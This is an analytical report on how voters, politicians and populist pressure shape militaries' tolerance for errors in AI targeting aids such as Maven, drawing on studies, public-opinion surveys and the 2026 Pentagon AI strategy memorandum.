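# How domestic political pressure changes militaries' risk tolerance for AI decision aids

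## What AI decision aids do and how a military's risk tolerance shows

An AI decision aid is software that sorts data and recommends targets, assessments or plans, while a person formally decides. Armed forces use these aids mainly to find, rank and check targets. The best known are the Maven Smart System in the United States, Gospel and Lavender in Israel, and Delta in Ukraine. These aids make mistakes, so a military that relies on them must decide how many mistakes to accept in return for speed and reach. Commanders and engineers make much of that choice, but voters, politicians and the press at home can pressure them as they make it. To tell whether such pressure has changed anything, one has to know where in the process the choice is made and what evidence it leaves.

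### How a decision aid differs from an autonomous weapon

In *Beyond Targeting*, Georgetown University analysts Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) found no clean definition of decision aids in the literature and described them by their functions. An aid takes in many kinds of data, extracts what a particular user needs, lets users build their own displays, automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, gives everyone the same picture of the situation, and passes results directly to other military systems.

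Militaries had computerised decision support long before modern AI. The older tools follow fixed rules and always give the same output for the same input. One might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, for example. The newer tools extract statistical patterns from large data sets, and users often cannot follow how they get from input to output. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) draw this contrast in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*. They also warn that calling the software "support" or an "aid" implies that it improves human judgement, when it sometimes appears to weaken it.

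Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish these weapons from decision aids by how errors lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision aid causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The safety of a decision aid therefore depends heavily on whether users can challenge or discard its output.

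The same equipment can serve as a decision aid or an autonomous weapon, depending on its configuration and the orders in force. The American Patriot air defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire on a target the system has detected, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself. The distinction still matters in law and policy because the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, number 3000.09, does not cover decision aids, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

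### One recommendation, from data to review

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a case that illustrates the stages. Analysts ask an aid to find targets in their area. The aid combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social media posts in which nearby civilians mention unusual military movement.

The aid then assigns a score to each candidate. In image recognition, the final layer of a neural network produces one raw number for each class of object, and a function called softmax turns those numbers into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. For raw numbers z₁, z₂ and so on, the score for class i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes. Raw numbers of 2 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "neither" give scores of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Engineers often read such a score as a probability, but this is justified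 only when the new image resembles the training images. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff give the obvious example of a network that is trained on summer photographs of exposed vehicles and then given images of half-hidden ones in winter.

The next setting is the threshold, the score above which the aid flags a person or object as a possible target. Lowering it finds more real targets but also flags more things that are not targets. A person then checks what the aid has flagged. This check can be a fresh look at the raw imagery or a few seconds with a summary, and its thoroughness matters because an aid's errors are not always obvious. In a US Air Force trial of AI planning aids that Breaking Defense (2025) covered, the software produced more plans faster, but some had subtle faults that only a person who knows sensors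 would catch, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather.

American officers also estimate the harm to civilians. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing, sets out five questions for them:

- Can I positively identify the object?
- Are there civilians or protected places within the weapon's effects?
- Would another weapon or method of attack spare them and still accomplish the mission?
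- If not, how many people will the attack probably injure or kill?
- Is that harm excessive for the military advantage, and do the rules require me to send the decision to a higher command?

The casualty estimate comes from the area affected, an assumed population density for day or night, and a multiplier. It leaves out weapon malfunctions, delivery errors and unknown passers-by. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) tells commanders not to treat these estimates as ground truth.

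The strike then needs approval. Under the procedure of that period, a harm estimate above a set cutoff made the target "sensitive", and according to the 2009 briefing, only the President or the Secretary of Defense could approve sensitive targets. The aid may still be in use during approval. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's case, the target prepares to move, the only munition within reach has a larger blast radius, and the aid issues a new harm estimate. The commander and a military lawyer have to weigh the target's escape against the added danger to civilians.

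After the strike, analysts review the damage. In the American air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, Maven could process damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). A military can also learn from its errors during this review. Lowrance and colleagues want every false detection added to the training data as a negative example, which requires someone to notice that it was false.

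### Six settings that show risk tolerance

Risk tolerance is how much expected error or harm an organisation accepts for a given gain. Militaries rarely state it as a single figure. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* notes that the US Army's targeting manual lets commanders decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, advises commanders to prepare their forces to change software settings as risk tolerance changes. An outsider has to infer a military's risk tolerance from six settings.

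The threshold shows a military's risk tolerance most directly. Lowering it, with everything else unchanged, means accepting more false targets in order to miss fewer real ones.

The depth of the human check is the next place to look. Lowrance and colleagues propose making it adjustable with a knob on which the commander sets a risk tolerance from 0 to 100. A controller combines that number with the aid's confidence in each detection. Suppose the commander sets 33 and the aid reports 66. The controller treats 33 as half "low" and half "moderate", and 66 as half "moderate" and half "high". Four of its nine rules then apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and every rule calls for some amount of human involvement between 0 and 1. The average decides the outcome. Above 0.75, people verify every stage. Below 0.25, software runs every stage except the final authorisation, which always stays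 with a person. In between, people step in when the aid's confidence or its assessment of collateral risk misses a strict standard. This is a design on paper, but commercial software already offers something comparable. Palantir, the company that makes Maven, has a tool that searches for schools, hospitals and homes around a proposed target. The search always covers the global no-strike list, a register of protected civilian sites. The customer chooses the radius, any further data sets and the number of checks, as its engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*

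A civilian harm limit is the number of expected civilian deaths that an officer of a given rank may accept in one strike. For some targets, the American limit was as high as 26 during the 2007 surge in Iraq, and it was nine in Afghanistan in 2010, according to a former officer cited in Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016). The Pentagon removed the numerical cutoff from its doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reported, so anyone studying American practice since then has had to rely more on the other settings.

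One sign of a military's risk tolerance is the rank that may approve a strike. Early in the Afghan war, the four-star general at US Central Command had to approve every bomb, according to David Deptula, a retired general who helped run that air campaign. Moving approval down the chain saves time but removes a chance for someone further from the fight to refuse.

How much a military tests an aid before fielding it also shows its risk tolerance, because a military that tests little accepts an unknown error rate. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the commercial AI models inside some American aids may not have been tested enough for security and reliability, and they call for a Pentagon-wide purchasing standard. CSET also recommends regular certification for units that use an aid and examinations for operators who take part in lethal operations.

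Contracts can also prohibit certain uses. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and according to Klare, the Pentagon then barred the company from its work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI quickly signed its own deal. A buyer that drops a supplier over a restriction may want to take the risk that the restriction prevents, or it may just object to the supplier having a veto. Outsiders cannot easily tell these motives apart.

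No single setting shows a military's risk tolerance, because one can offset another. A low threshold with a thorough human check may let through fewer errors than a high threshold with a cursory one. The clearest evidence of a shift is several settings moving in the same direction at once. That happened in the American campaign against Islamic State from late 2015. The Pentagon let the commander in the field approve strikes that Central Command had previously decided, and the permitted civilian toll rose to as many as ten in several areas. Earlier rules had allowed civilian casualties only in a few very limited cases. Officials told Military Times that seeking approval from above took time and could let fleeting targets escape. The change also fitted a more aggressive strategy that the Defense Secretary had announced that October.

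### Belief, accuracy and staffing

A loose setting does not prove that a commander has a high tolerance for risk. Suppose an aid flags 1,000 objects, one in ten of them wrongly, and analysts catch half of the errors, so 50 false targets go forward. A commander who knows these figures and proceeds has accepted 50 errors. Another commander who uses the same setting but believes that only one in 50 flags is wrong expects ten false targets to go forward, and so has accepted a fifth as many errors.

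The second commander is wrong about the aid's accuracy. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that in 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program that did well in ideal conditions but failed after a small change to the test. Its accuracy was about 25 per cent, while its confidence was 90 per cent. An officer who trusted that confidence figure would have run a large risk without choosing to. Better testing corrects that mistake, but it would not change the mind of an officer who knew the true accuracy and went ahead.

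Real accuracy can also change while belief and tolerance stay the same. Pentagon data that became public in 2024 put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, according to Air Force Times. Those figures are a poor guide to the system today, but they illustrate how an unchanged threshold that let through a tolerable number of errors on a clear day would let through far more in fog. Accuracy can also fall when a system is used in a new place. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, give the example of a model that learns to spot flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston and may then do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

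Lack of time or staff is the hardest of the three to separate from risk tolerance. On the first day of the Iran campaign, an American missile struck a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the tool that held the note had no link to the official target database, and nobody updated the entry, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, described targeting as a dying career field and recalled that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill its posts. These facts point to bad data and too few staff. Yet American procedure also includes target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence, and it remains unclear whether anyone did this before the strike. If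 a commander had the staff for vetting but skipped it, that showed the commander's tolerance for risk, whereas if no staff were available, the tolerance was higher up the chain of command, with whoever knew of the shortage and kept up the pace of strikes anyway.

The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reported that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence. The tighter procedures are a move towards caution, but the added verification is an attempt to raise accuracy and could leave risk tolerance unchanged.

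### Who bears the risk

The risk from a decision aid falls on a military's own troops, on civilians near the target and on the political leaders who answer for the result. Protecting one group often exposes another. Lowrance and colleagues expect a commander to accept more risk from the software when friendly forces are about to be overrun, and less in a dense city. Soldiers under attack can die while someone checks the software's output, but a hasty check in a city can kill civilians. The Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction recognizes the same tradeoff and allows danger to friendly forces and "strategic risk" to outweigh the civilian harm estimate.

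Forces can also accept more risk to their own troops to reduce the risk to bystanders. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, then an F-16 pilot, was escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from buildings in a town. The rules permitted him to bomb the buildings, but he and his wingman held back because they feared for the people nearby. The soldiers stayed under fire, though it did them little damage, until a gunship arrived 15 minutes later and took out the firing positions. The dilemma was easier because the pilots could wait for a better-suited weapon, and a commander in a faster war may not have the time or the weapon.

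Political leaders also face the risk of blame. The 2009 briefing lists "potential political consequences" among the things that can make a target sensitive, so a strike may need approval from top leaders because it might embarrass the government as well as because it might kill many people. Leaders who keep the power of approval can stop such strikes, but others bear the risk of the delay. Planners told Deptula that in Syria in 2015 approval for a target could take more than 45 days, and that they could not attack some targets without complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. He argues that such restrictions lead to deaths, and cites a night in Afghanistan when they kept American forces from striking the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. Nobody can count the deaths that a strike would have prevented, but the civilians endangered by a looser rule are easier to count, at least afterwards.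 Leaders who fear blame for a visible mistake therefore have a reason to prefer the slow procedure. When the public blames them for inaction instead, they have a reason to approve strikes faster, which puts civilians in more danger.

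## What counts as domestic political pressure

Domestic political pressure is pressure on a military from its own country's voters, politicians, parties or press. It can make leaders more or less cautious, depending largely on what people at home are demanding. Some want leaders to overrule an elite they see as obstructive. Others want visible results, or a reason to trust the military again after a failure.

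### Populist pressure, visible results and legitimacy crises

Political scientists commonly define populism as the belief that society is divided into a pure people and a corrupt elite, and that politics should express the people's general will. The University of Oslo explains in its definition that this division is moral. Populists consider the people authentic and the elite inauthentic, whereas socialists separate groups by economic position. Scholars also call populism a "thin" ideology because it is usually combined with a fuller set of ideas.

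Populist pressure on a military presents experts, lawyers and officials as an elite obstructing the people's will. In targeting, that elite would most likely be the lawyers who review strikes, the engineers who test software and the analysts who estimate civilian harm. Evidence could settle a minister's complaint that legal review takes six hours, but a record of good legal advice will not answer an accusation that the lawyers are betraying the nation. A minister's tone is a poor guide to whether the pressure is populist, since a polite minister may want the experts gone and a rude one may have no quarrel with them. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser, two leading scholars of populism, treat it as a set of ideas, in contrast to an approach that treats it as a style of bad manners and broken dress codes meant to attract media attention.

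Populist pressure can favour either more force or less. For example, a populist who opposes foreign wars can accuse the generals of wasting ordinary soldiers' lives. The effect of populist pressure on risk tolerance depends on the ideas that accompany it and on which officials it discredits.

A demand for visible results is pressure to produce outputs that can be counted and shown, such as targets struck or systems fielded. *Fighting in the War Room* (Chávez and Gannon, 2023) gives an example from 1998, when President Clinton was planning his response to al-Qaeda's bombing of two American embassies. He told a senior officer that the sight of commandos jumping out of helicopters would scare the group more than any cruise missile, and would have a good effect "even if we don't get the big guys". Clinton valued the spectacle apart from any capture, though he used cruise missiles in the end.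 With decision aids, the danger is that some results are much easier to show than others. A ministry can publish the number of targets its software found this week, but it will struggle to count the bad strikes that a slow check prevented.

A legitimacy crisis is a sharp loss of public belief that a military or government deserves its authority, usually after a failure or scandal. It differs from unpopularity because voters can intensely dislike a president and still accept the president's right to command. Leaders have a reason to show force after failing to stop an attack, but a reason to show restraint if their forces killed civilians. A crisis can also create the other pressures, for example when a discredited government tries to recover by announcing how many targets it has hit, or blames its own lawyers for the failure.

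### Threat, ambition and lobbying

Enemy action can change a military's risk tolerance even without domestic political pressure. A force under missile attack may lower the threshold on its targeting software because missing a launcher has become more dangerous. But an attack also frightens the public, so military need and political pressure often arise at the same time and are hard to tell apart.

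Another explanation is ambition inside the services. Chávez and Gannon review a large literature that blames the military itself for relying too much on technology. In this account, officers pursue their own organisations' interests and expect advanced equipment to clear away the confusion of war. A general who wants a targeting system to enlarge their command is not responding to the public, even if the purchase proves popular.

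A company that sells targeting software gains when more units use it, and may lobby ministers or legislators for wider use. This lobbying is hard to separate from domestic pressure when the company's factory is in a legislator's district, because the legislator may be responding to the company, to the voters who work there, or to both. Suppliers do not always want looser rules, as Anthropic showed when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons.

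### How the pressure arrives

Voters and newspapers cannot change a threshold themselves. Politicians have to turn their demands into something that officers and engineers act on, and they have five main ways to do it:

- **Appointments and dismissals.** A leader can replace a cautious general or lawyer with someone more willing to approve strikes. Those who remain may take the hint without receiving an order.
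- **Directives.** A ministry can tell its forces to adopt AI faster or to test it more thoroughly. The Pentagon's strategy memorandum of January 2026 is one example.
- **Budgets.** A legislature can pay for targeting software while cutting the staff who check its output. The rules stay the same but each check gets shorter.
- **Performance measures.** Commanders whose superiors judge them by targets struck have a reason to accept more doubtful ones.
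- **Rules of engagement.** These orders say when and at whom forces may fire. They can change the number of civilian deaths an officer may accept, as Israel's orders of October 2023 did.

Leaders can also keep rejecting the military's proposals until it offers one they like. Chávez and Gannon take an example from the political scientist Andrew Payne's account of the American withdrawal from Iraq. After the 2010 midterm elections, President Obama asked for options for a force to stay behind. General Lloyd Austin proposed 20,000 to 24,000 troops. The White House refused, and he came back with 19,000, then a "minimally acceptable" 16,000, then a "bare bones" 10,000. When the figure reached 8,000, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Michael Mullen, sent the president a rare memo warning that the mission could not succeed.

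In this case the refusals left a record. But an officer who expects a refusal may never make the proposal, and to outsiders the military then seems to have chosen the politically convenient option on its own. The same could happen with a decision aid if engineers choose a threshold they think the minister will like.

### Three tests of whether politics was the cause

In *War on the Ballot* (2023), Payne asks how electoral constraints made presidents depart from what they would otherwise have done. Answering this requires evidence of which option the president thought best on military and diplomatic grounds. Such evidence is rare for something as technical as an AI setting, so this report has to approach the question indirectly, with three tests.

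A change in the rules looks political if it follows a political event and not a battlefield one, as when a rule loosens the week after an election while the front is quiet. But politicians can also postpone a decision until an election is over. Payne's article *Presidents, Politics, and Military Strategy* concludes that electoral considerations led presidents to delay unpopular decisions as well as to weaken controversial options. In March 1964, President Johnson told his national security adviser, "I've got to win an election", and said that a decision on Vietnam could be made only after that (*War on the Ballot Review*). He escalated the war in 1965, so anyone who checked only the preceding weeks for political events would have missed the election's influence.

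If elected leaders imposed the change over their commanders' objections, service ambition is an unlikely cause. If a commander asked for it first, politics is a less likely cause, though the commander may have been anticipating what politicians wanted. Drafts and rejected proposals are better evidence of who wanted the change than the final order, which is usually signed by whoever had the authority to issue it.

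**Did anyone reverse the change when the politics shifted but the threat did not?** This is the strongest test because it holds the threat constant, but it is also the one that can be applied least often. A failure to reverse the change proves little, since a new government may find that the experienced lawyers have left and the software contract has years to run.

The Iraq withdrawal illustrates the tests. The timing fits a political explanation, because the acceptable number of troops fell as Obama's 2012 campaign approached. But it also fits the agreement the Bush administration signed in 2008, which required American forces to leave by the end of 2011, and Iraqi politicians' refusal to grant legal immunity to any that stayed. The result of the second test is clearer, because the White House pushed the numbers down against the advice of its senior officers. The third test is inconclusive,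 because by the time American troops returned in 2014, Islamic State had captured Mosul and the threat had changed. The evidence supports the claim that electoral politics shrank the options, but not that it caused the whole withdrawal.

### Unpopular presidents and high-tech force

Chávez and Gannon tested the influence of domestic politics across a much larger set of cases. They treat the choice of how to fight as a bargain between the military, which offers a range of options it considers workable, and the president, who has a separate range that is politically acceptable. They argue that as more of the public disapproves of the president, the politically acceptable range moves towards high-tech force, for three reasons.

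The main source of domestic political pressure is casualties. Chávez and Gannon cite an experiment by Dill and Schubiger in which the wish to minimise American military deaths affected public support for using force more than any other consideration, including moral and legal ones. High-tech force also gives civilian leaders more control. A president cannot direct how soldiers enter a city, but can order a particular drone strike, and Obama personally approved the names on a list of people to be killed. Governments can also more easily keep such operations secret or present them in a flattering way.

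The data come from Gannon and Chávez (2023), in *A Wiki-based Dataset of Military Operations with Novel Strategic Technologies (MONSTr)*, which covers American military operations from 1989 to 2021 and uses Wikipedia as its only source. It records whether each operation used any of six means of force. Chávez and Gannon ranked these by political risk, from highest to lowest:

1. ground troops
2. paramilitary forces
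3. close air support, in which pilots fly low to help troops in combat
4. aerial bombing
5. cruise missiles
6. drones, which rank below cruise missiles because an operator can still call them off after launch

Most operations combined several means, so the researchers scored each operation in three ways. One score ranked the combination, another used only the riskiest means, and the last averaged the risk of all the means. On all three, a lower score indicates a more high-tech operation. The researchers compared the scores with the president's disapproval rating in the month before each operation. That rating averaged 44 per cent and ranged from 9 to 69.

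Chávez and Gannon control for whether allies took part, whether a major non-state armed group was present, cumulative American casualties, urban and rugged terrain, oil exports to the United States, distance from Washington and from the nearest major American base, and how far into the campaign the operation took place. They also compare each president only with himself, so that a generally cautious president does not distort the result. For each score, they ran a basic model and two that account for operations belonging to the same war or campaign.

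In all nine models, higher disapproval went with more high-tech force, and every result was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The coefficients run from −0.023 to −0.068 per percentage point of disapproval. The models are ordinal probits, which assume that a continuous level of risk underlies the ranked scores, with normally distributed random variation that has a standard deviation of 1. Ten extra points of disapproval therefore lower the underlying level by 0.23 to 0.68 standard deviations. If an operation had a 50 per cent chance of scoring above a given step on the scale, those ten points would reduce that chance to 41 per cent with the smallest coefficient and 25 per cent with the largest. The effect is substantial, but its size varies widely with the choice of score and model.

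Operations with allies tended to be less high-tech, which Chávez and Gannon expected because governments that share the blame have less need to avoid risk. But higher American casualties were also associated with less high-tech force in every model, which is odd if presidents turn to technology because they fear casualties. Chávez and Gannon suggest that the military was replacing losses in campaigns that already relied on troops.

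Another problem is that presidents often become less popular during their terms, and drones became more available during the same years. The models control for the length of each campaign but not for the calendar year, so improving technology could explain some of the apparent effect of disapproval. The comparisons within a single war reduce this concern but don't remove it.

The study also only partly meets the three tests. It measures disapproval before the operation, but bad news from a war can itself make a president unpopular. It does not record who chose the means of force in each case. Disapproval falls as well as rises, so the study could look for reversals, but its models do not examine them separately. The data exclude CIA strikes, and therefore much of the drone campaign that best illustrates the theory. The study is a conference paper, which Gannon's July 2023 CV lists as under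 review. The dataset was published in *International Interactions*.

For decision aids, the larger limitation is that the study covers one country and technology in general. A cruise missile and a target-ranking program are both high-tech, but the scores don't measure how many false targets a commander would accept. A shift to high-tech force reduces the risk to a country's own troops, but it can raise or lower the risk to civilians. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Chávez and Gannon recall a 2009 airstrike on a hijacked fuel tanker in Afghanistan that killed more than 90 people, most of them civilians. President Hamid Karzai asked why nobody had sent ground troops to recover the tanker. A German officer called in that strike, so it is weak evidence about American elections. But their paper cites Van Wie and Walden, who found that units with armoured vehicles caused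 fewer civilian casualties than units on foot, because protected soldiers had more time to tell fighters from bystanders. The study makes it plausible that weak leaders prefer tools that keep their own troops out of danger, but it doesn't show whether they also accept more error from those tools.

### What the public will accept

If voters strongly opposed military AI, leaders who relied on it would be taking a political risk. The best recent evidence suggests that they mostly do not. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, analysed an online survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, which the polling company Ipsos carried out between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The six uses varied in whether they involved lethal force and in how much they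 left to the machine. Four are relevant here:

| Country | Analyse satellite images for supply routes | Identify targets for air strikes | Suggest attack options in combat | Destroy enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
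| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |

*Average ratings from Jungherr and colleagues. The midpoint of the scale is 4.*

The first three columns describe the work of decision aids, and every average in them is above the midpoint. Support drops when the machine kills without human intervention, but the average falls below 4 only in Britain. Comparisons between countries require some caution, because people in different places may use the scale differently, and Chinese respondents may have been careful about what they told a pollster. Only about 5 per cent of the variation in overall support was between countries, and most of it was between people in the same country.

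The strongest predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society in general. Each extra point of that belief on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each point of willingness to use military force. The researchers were surprised that people with more confidence in international rules were slightly more supportive. They were also surprised that people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive, perhaps because these people thought their own country had to have such a dangerous technology. Views of other powers mattered in some places. In Germany, Finland, Italy and Spain, for instance, people who distrusted Russia more tended to be more supportive.

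Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together, but it did predict lower support for the fully autonomous system. Even on that system, many people seem to hold conflicting views. Germans gave an average of 6.17 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never decide over life and death without human control, yet rated a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention at 4.15. The question described it as a defence system, which may have made it sound more acceptable.

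Jungherr and colleagues call public opinion "conditionally permissive", meaning that people give governments wide room to use AI for finding targets and planning attacks, and restrain them mainly when no person is involved in the killing. A military may therefore avoid most public opposition to a decision aid by formally keeping a human decision-maker, even if that person spends only a few seconds on each target. But this permission is not pressure, because people who tolerate target-finding software have not asked anyone to lower its threshold, and a politician who wants stricter checks would not obviously lose votes over them.

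The survey had no questions about error rates or civilian deaths, so it cannot show how much risk the public would tolerate. Someone who rates AI target identification at 5 out of 7 may be imagining software that is nearly always right. Many people had no settled view. In France, 28.5 per cent chose "cannot assess" for all six uses, against 6.6 per cent in China. The survey also left out Ukraine and Israel, whose publics have direct experience of a war in which their own forces use these aids. Jungherr and colleagues think that unease about autonomous killing could spread to other military uses of AI if political actors linked the two. A widely reported failure might help them do so, but the survey came too early to measure the effect of the school strike in Minab, because the campaign against Iran began only two days before fieldwork ended.

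## Populist pressure and procurement in the United States

When the public is permissive, a government can decide for itself how much risk to take with military AI, and in January 2026 the Trump administration decided to take more. The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, issued a six-page AI strategy memorandum dated 9 January, in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". He wrote mostly about how the Pentagon buys, tests and funds software, and very little about targeting. But procurement comes before use, and commanders cannot weigh the software's errors if nobody measured them before it arrived.

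### The January memorandum as a statement of risk tolerance

Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told Pentagon leaders that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. If he meant what AI researchers mean, which is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its makers or users intend, he was accepting software that sometimes misbehaves. In a large bureaucracy, the word can also mean agreement among all the offices concerned, in which case he was accepting incomplete sign-off. The passage is about how fast the department works, so he could have meant either. Both readings imply a higher tolerance for risk, but he did not say how large the risks of delay or imperfect alignment were, so nobody can tell from the sentence how much higher.

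His orders are more specific:

- A monthly Barrier Removal Board, set up by the under secretary for research and engineering, may waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes security authorisations, test and evaluation, certification and contracting.
- The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's AI work, must arrange with suppliers to field the latest models within 30 days of their public release. This becomes a primary criterion for buying a model.
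- Within 180 days, the Pentagon must put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services.
- The CDAO must measure how much people use each AI system and what it does for their missions. These measures will be the main basis for deciding which systems keep their funding.
- Anyone who refuses a CDAO request for data must justify the refusal to the under secretary within seven days.

As the last order shows, Hegseth's rules require officials to justify refusals but not approvals.

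Set against the six settings that reveal a military's risk tolerance, the orders directly loosen two and put pressure on a third:

| Setting | What Hegseth ordered | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Nothing | No direct change |
| Depth of the human check | Monthly reporting on the speed of seven flagship projects, one of which covers targeting | Indirect pressure to shorten it |
| Civilian harm limit | Nothing | No direct change |
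| Rank that may approve a strike | Nothing | No direct change |
| Testing before fielding | New models within 30 days, and a board that can waive testing rules | Looser |
| Limits in contracts | "Any lawful use" | Looser |

The change to testing is the largest. A model that needs three months of tests cannot meet a 30-day deadline unless its maker lets the Pentagon start testing before the public release, which some suppliers might allow. The procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman told WashingtonExec (2026) that the pace was "extraordinary" for a department that had spent years building ways to test software throughout its life. She also noted that Hegseth had added no compensating controls, which make up for skipped steps, to the waivers. For example, the board could waive a test on condition that analysts double-check the aid's output for its first three months.

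The contract language removes suppliers' limits on use, leaving only the law's. Some suppliers' limits reflect a company's ethics, but a company may also forbid a use because it knows its model does the job badly. The law restricts what a military may do with a decision aid but doesn't set a maximum error rate.

Hegseth's choice of metrics puts pressure on human checks of AI recommendations. One of the seven flagship projects, Agent Network, is to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it, including checking a recommendation, which takes time. A project leader who reports speed every month, and has no duty to report errors, has a reason to shorten that check.

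Hegseth borrowed the funding rule from commercial markets, where customers abandon bad products. The comparison partly holds, since soldiers do stop using tools that fail them. But the rule works only if users notice the failures, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should raise doubt, makes them less likely to do so. Hegseth also ordered a budget review of any exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI, so a unit may use a tool just to protect its budget. The rule's effect also depends heavily on how the CDAO defines "mission impact", the other half of the measure. If the definition takes wrong recommendations into account, the rule could reward accuracy.

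### The case for speed

Supporters of the strategy point first to China. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, predicts that China will subsidise its companies, steal intellectual property and use American technology to bring AI into its armed forces. It says the Pentagon, meanwhile, takes "two steps forward, one step back". The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute critical of the rush to adopt AI, quotes a stronger version of the argument from Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, who blames regulation and bureaucracy for the West having "empirically lost deterrence" against China. Palantir sells the Pentagon its main targeting software, so Sankar has a commercial interest in this conclusion, though that doesn't make it false.

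Most critics accept that there is a race but dispute what wins it. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that the advantage goes to the military that spreads a technology most widely, not the one that fields the newest version first. (Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.) Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer who wants faster adoption, reaches a similar view in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. He sorts the obstacles into eight groups, including immature technology, military culture, weak industry and the difficulty of making systems work together. A board can waive a testing rule, but the Pentagon would still be short of engineers, and a security clearance for a new one takes most of a year. If a lack of staff and data is holding the Pentagon back, a 30-day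 rule for new models speeds up a stage that isn't causing the delay.

Another weakness of the CFR commentary is that it says people who worry about military AI misunderstand the Pentagon's guardrails, such as human oversight and accountability. Some of those guardrails are Pentagon policy rather than law, and the new board can waive that kind of requirement.

A second argument is that delay kills soldiers. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Drones are not decision aids, but the estimate illustrates how much a force can lose by waiting a year for something that works. A faulty tool can also kill soldiers. In 2003 American Patriot batteries in Iraq, running in a largely automatic mode, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry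 recount that a Pentagon advisory panel later found that the operators had no way to question the system when its assumptions failed. A supporter of speed could answer that the Patriot had been tested for decades, so testing does not guarantee that a system is safe.

The two sides disagree about whether testing a tool would save more lives than would be lost during the delay. Let *b* be the number of lives the tool would save each month and *t* the months that testing takes. Let *p* be the probability that the tool has a serious fault which testing would catch, and *h* the number of people that fault would kill before users noticed it. Testing saves more lives than the delay loses when *p* × *h* is greater than *b* × *t*. Suppose a tool would save two lives a month and needs three months of tests, so six people would die during the delay whom the tool would have saved. If there is a one in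 five chance of a fault that would kill 20 people, testing saves four lives on average, and the military should field the tool now. It should wait if the fault would kill 50, because testing would then save ten lives on average.

Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment treats every system the same, but his strategy covers both chatbots that fill in travel forms, where *h* is close to zero, and software that proposes targets, where it may be very large. He also told officials to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war". In peacetime a delay causes few immediate deaths, so this instruction sets *b* much too high. Supporters can fairly reply that an army has to learn to use its tools before a war starts. Steckler warns that new doctrine, training and supply chains may come too late once a major war is under way. But peacetime is also when taking time to test does the least harm. The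 value of *h* should also include civilians, whom a leader thinking only of soldiers' lives may leave out.

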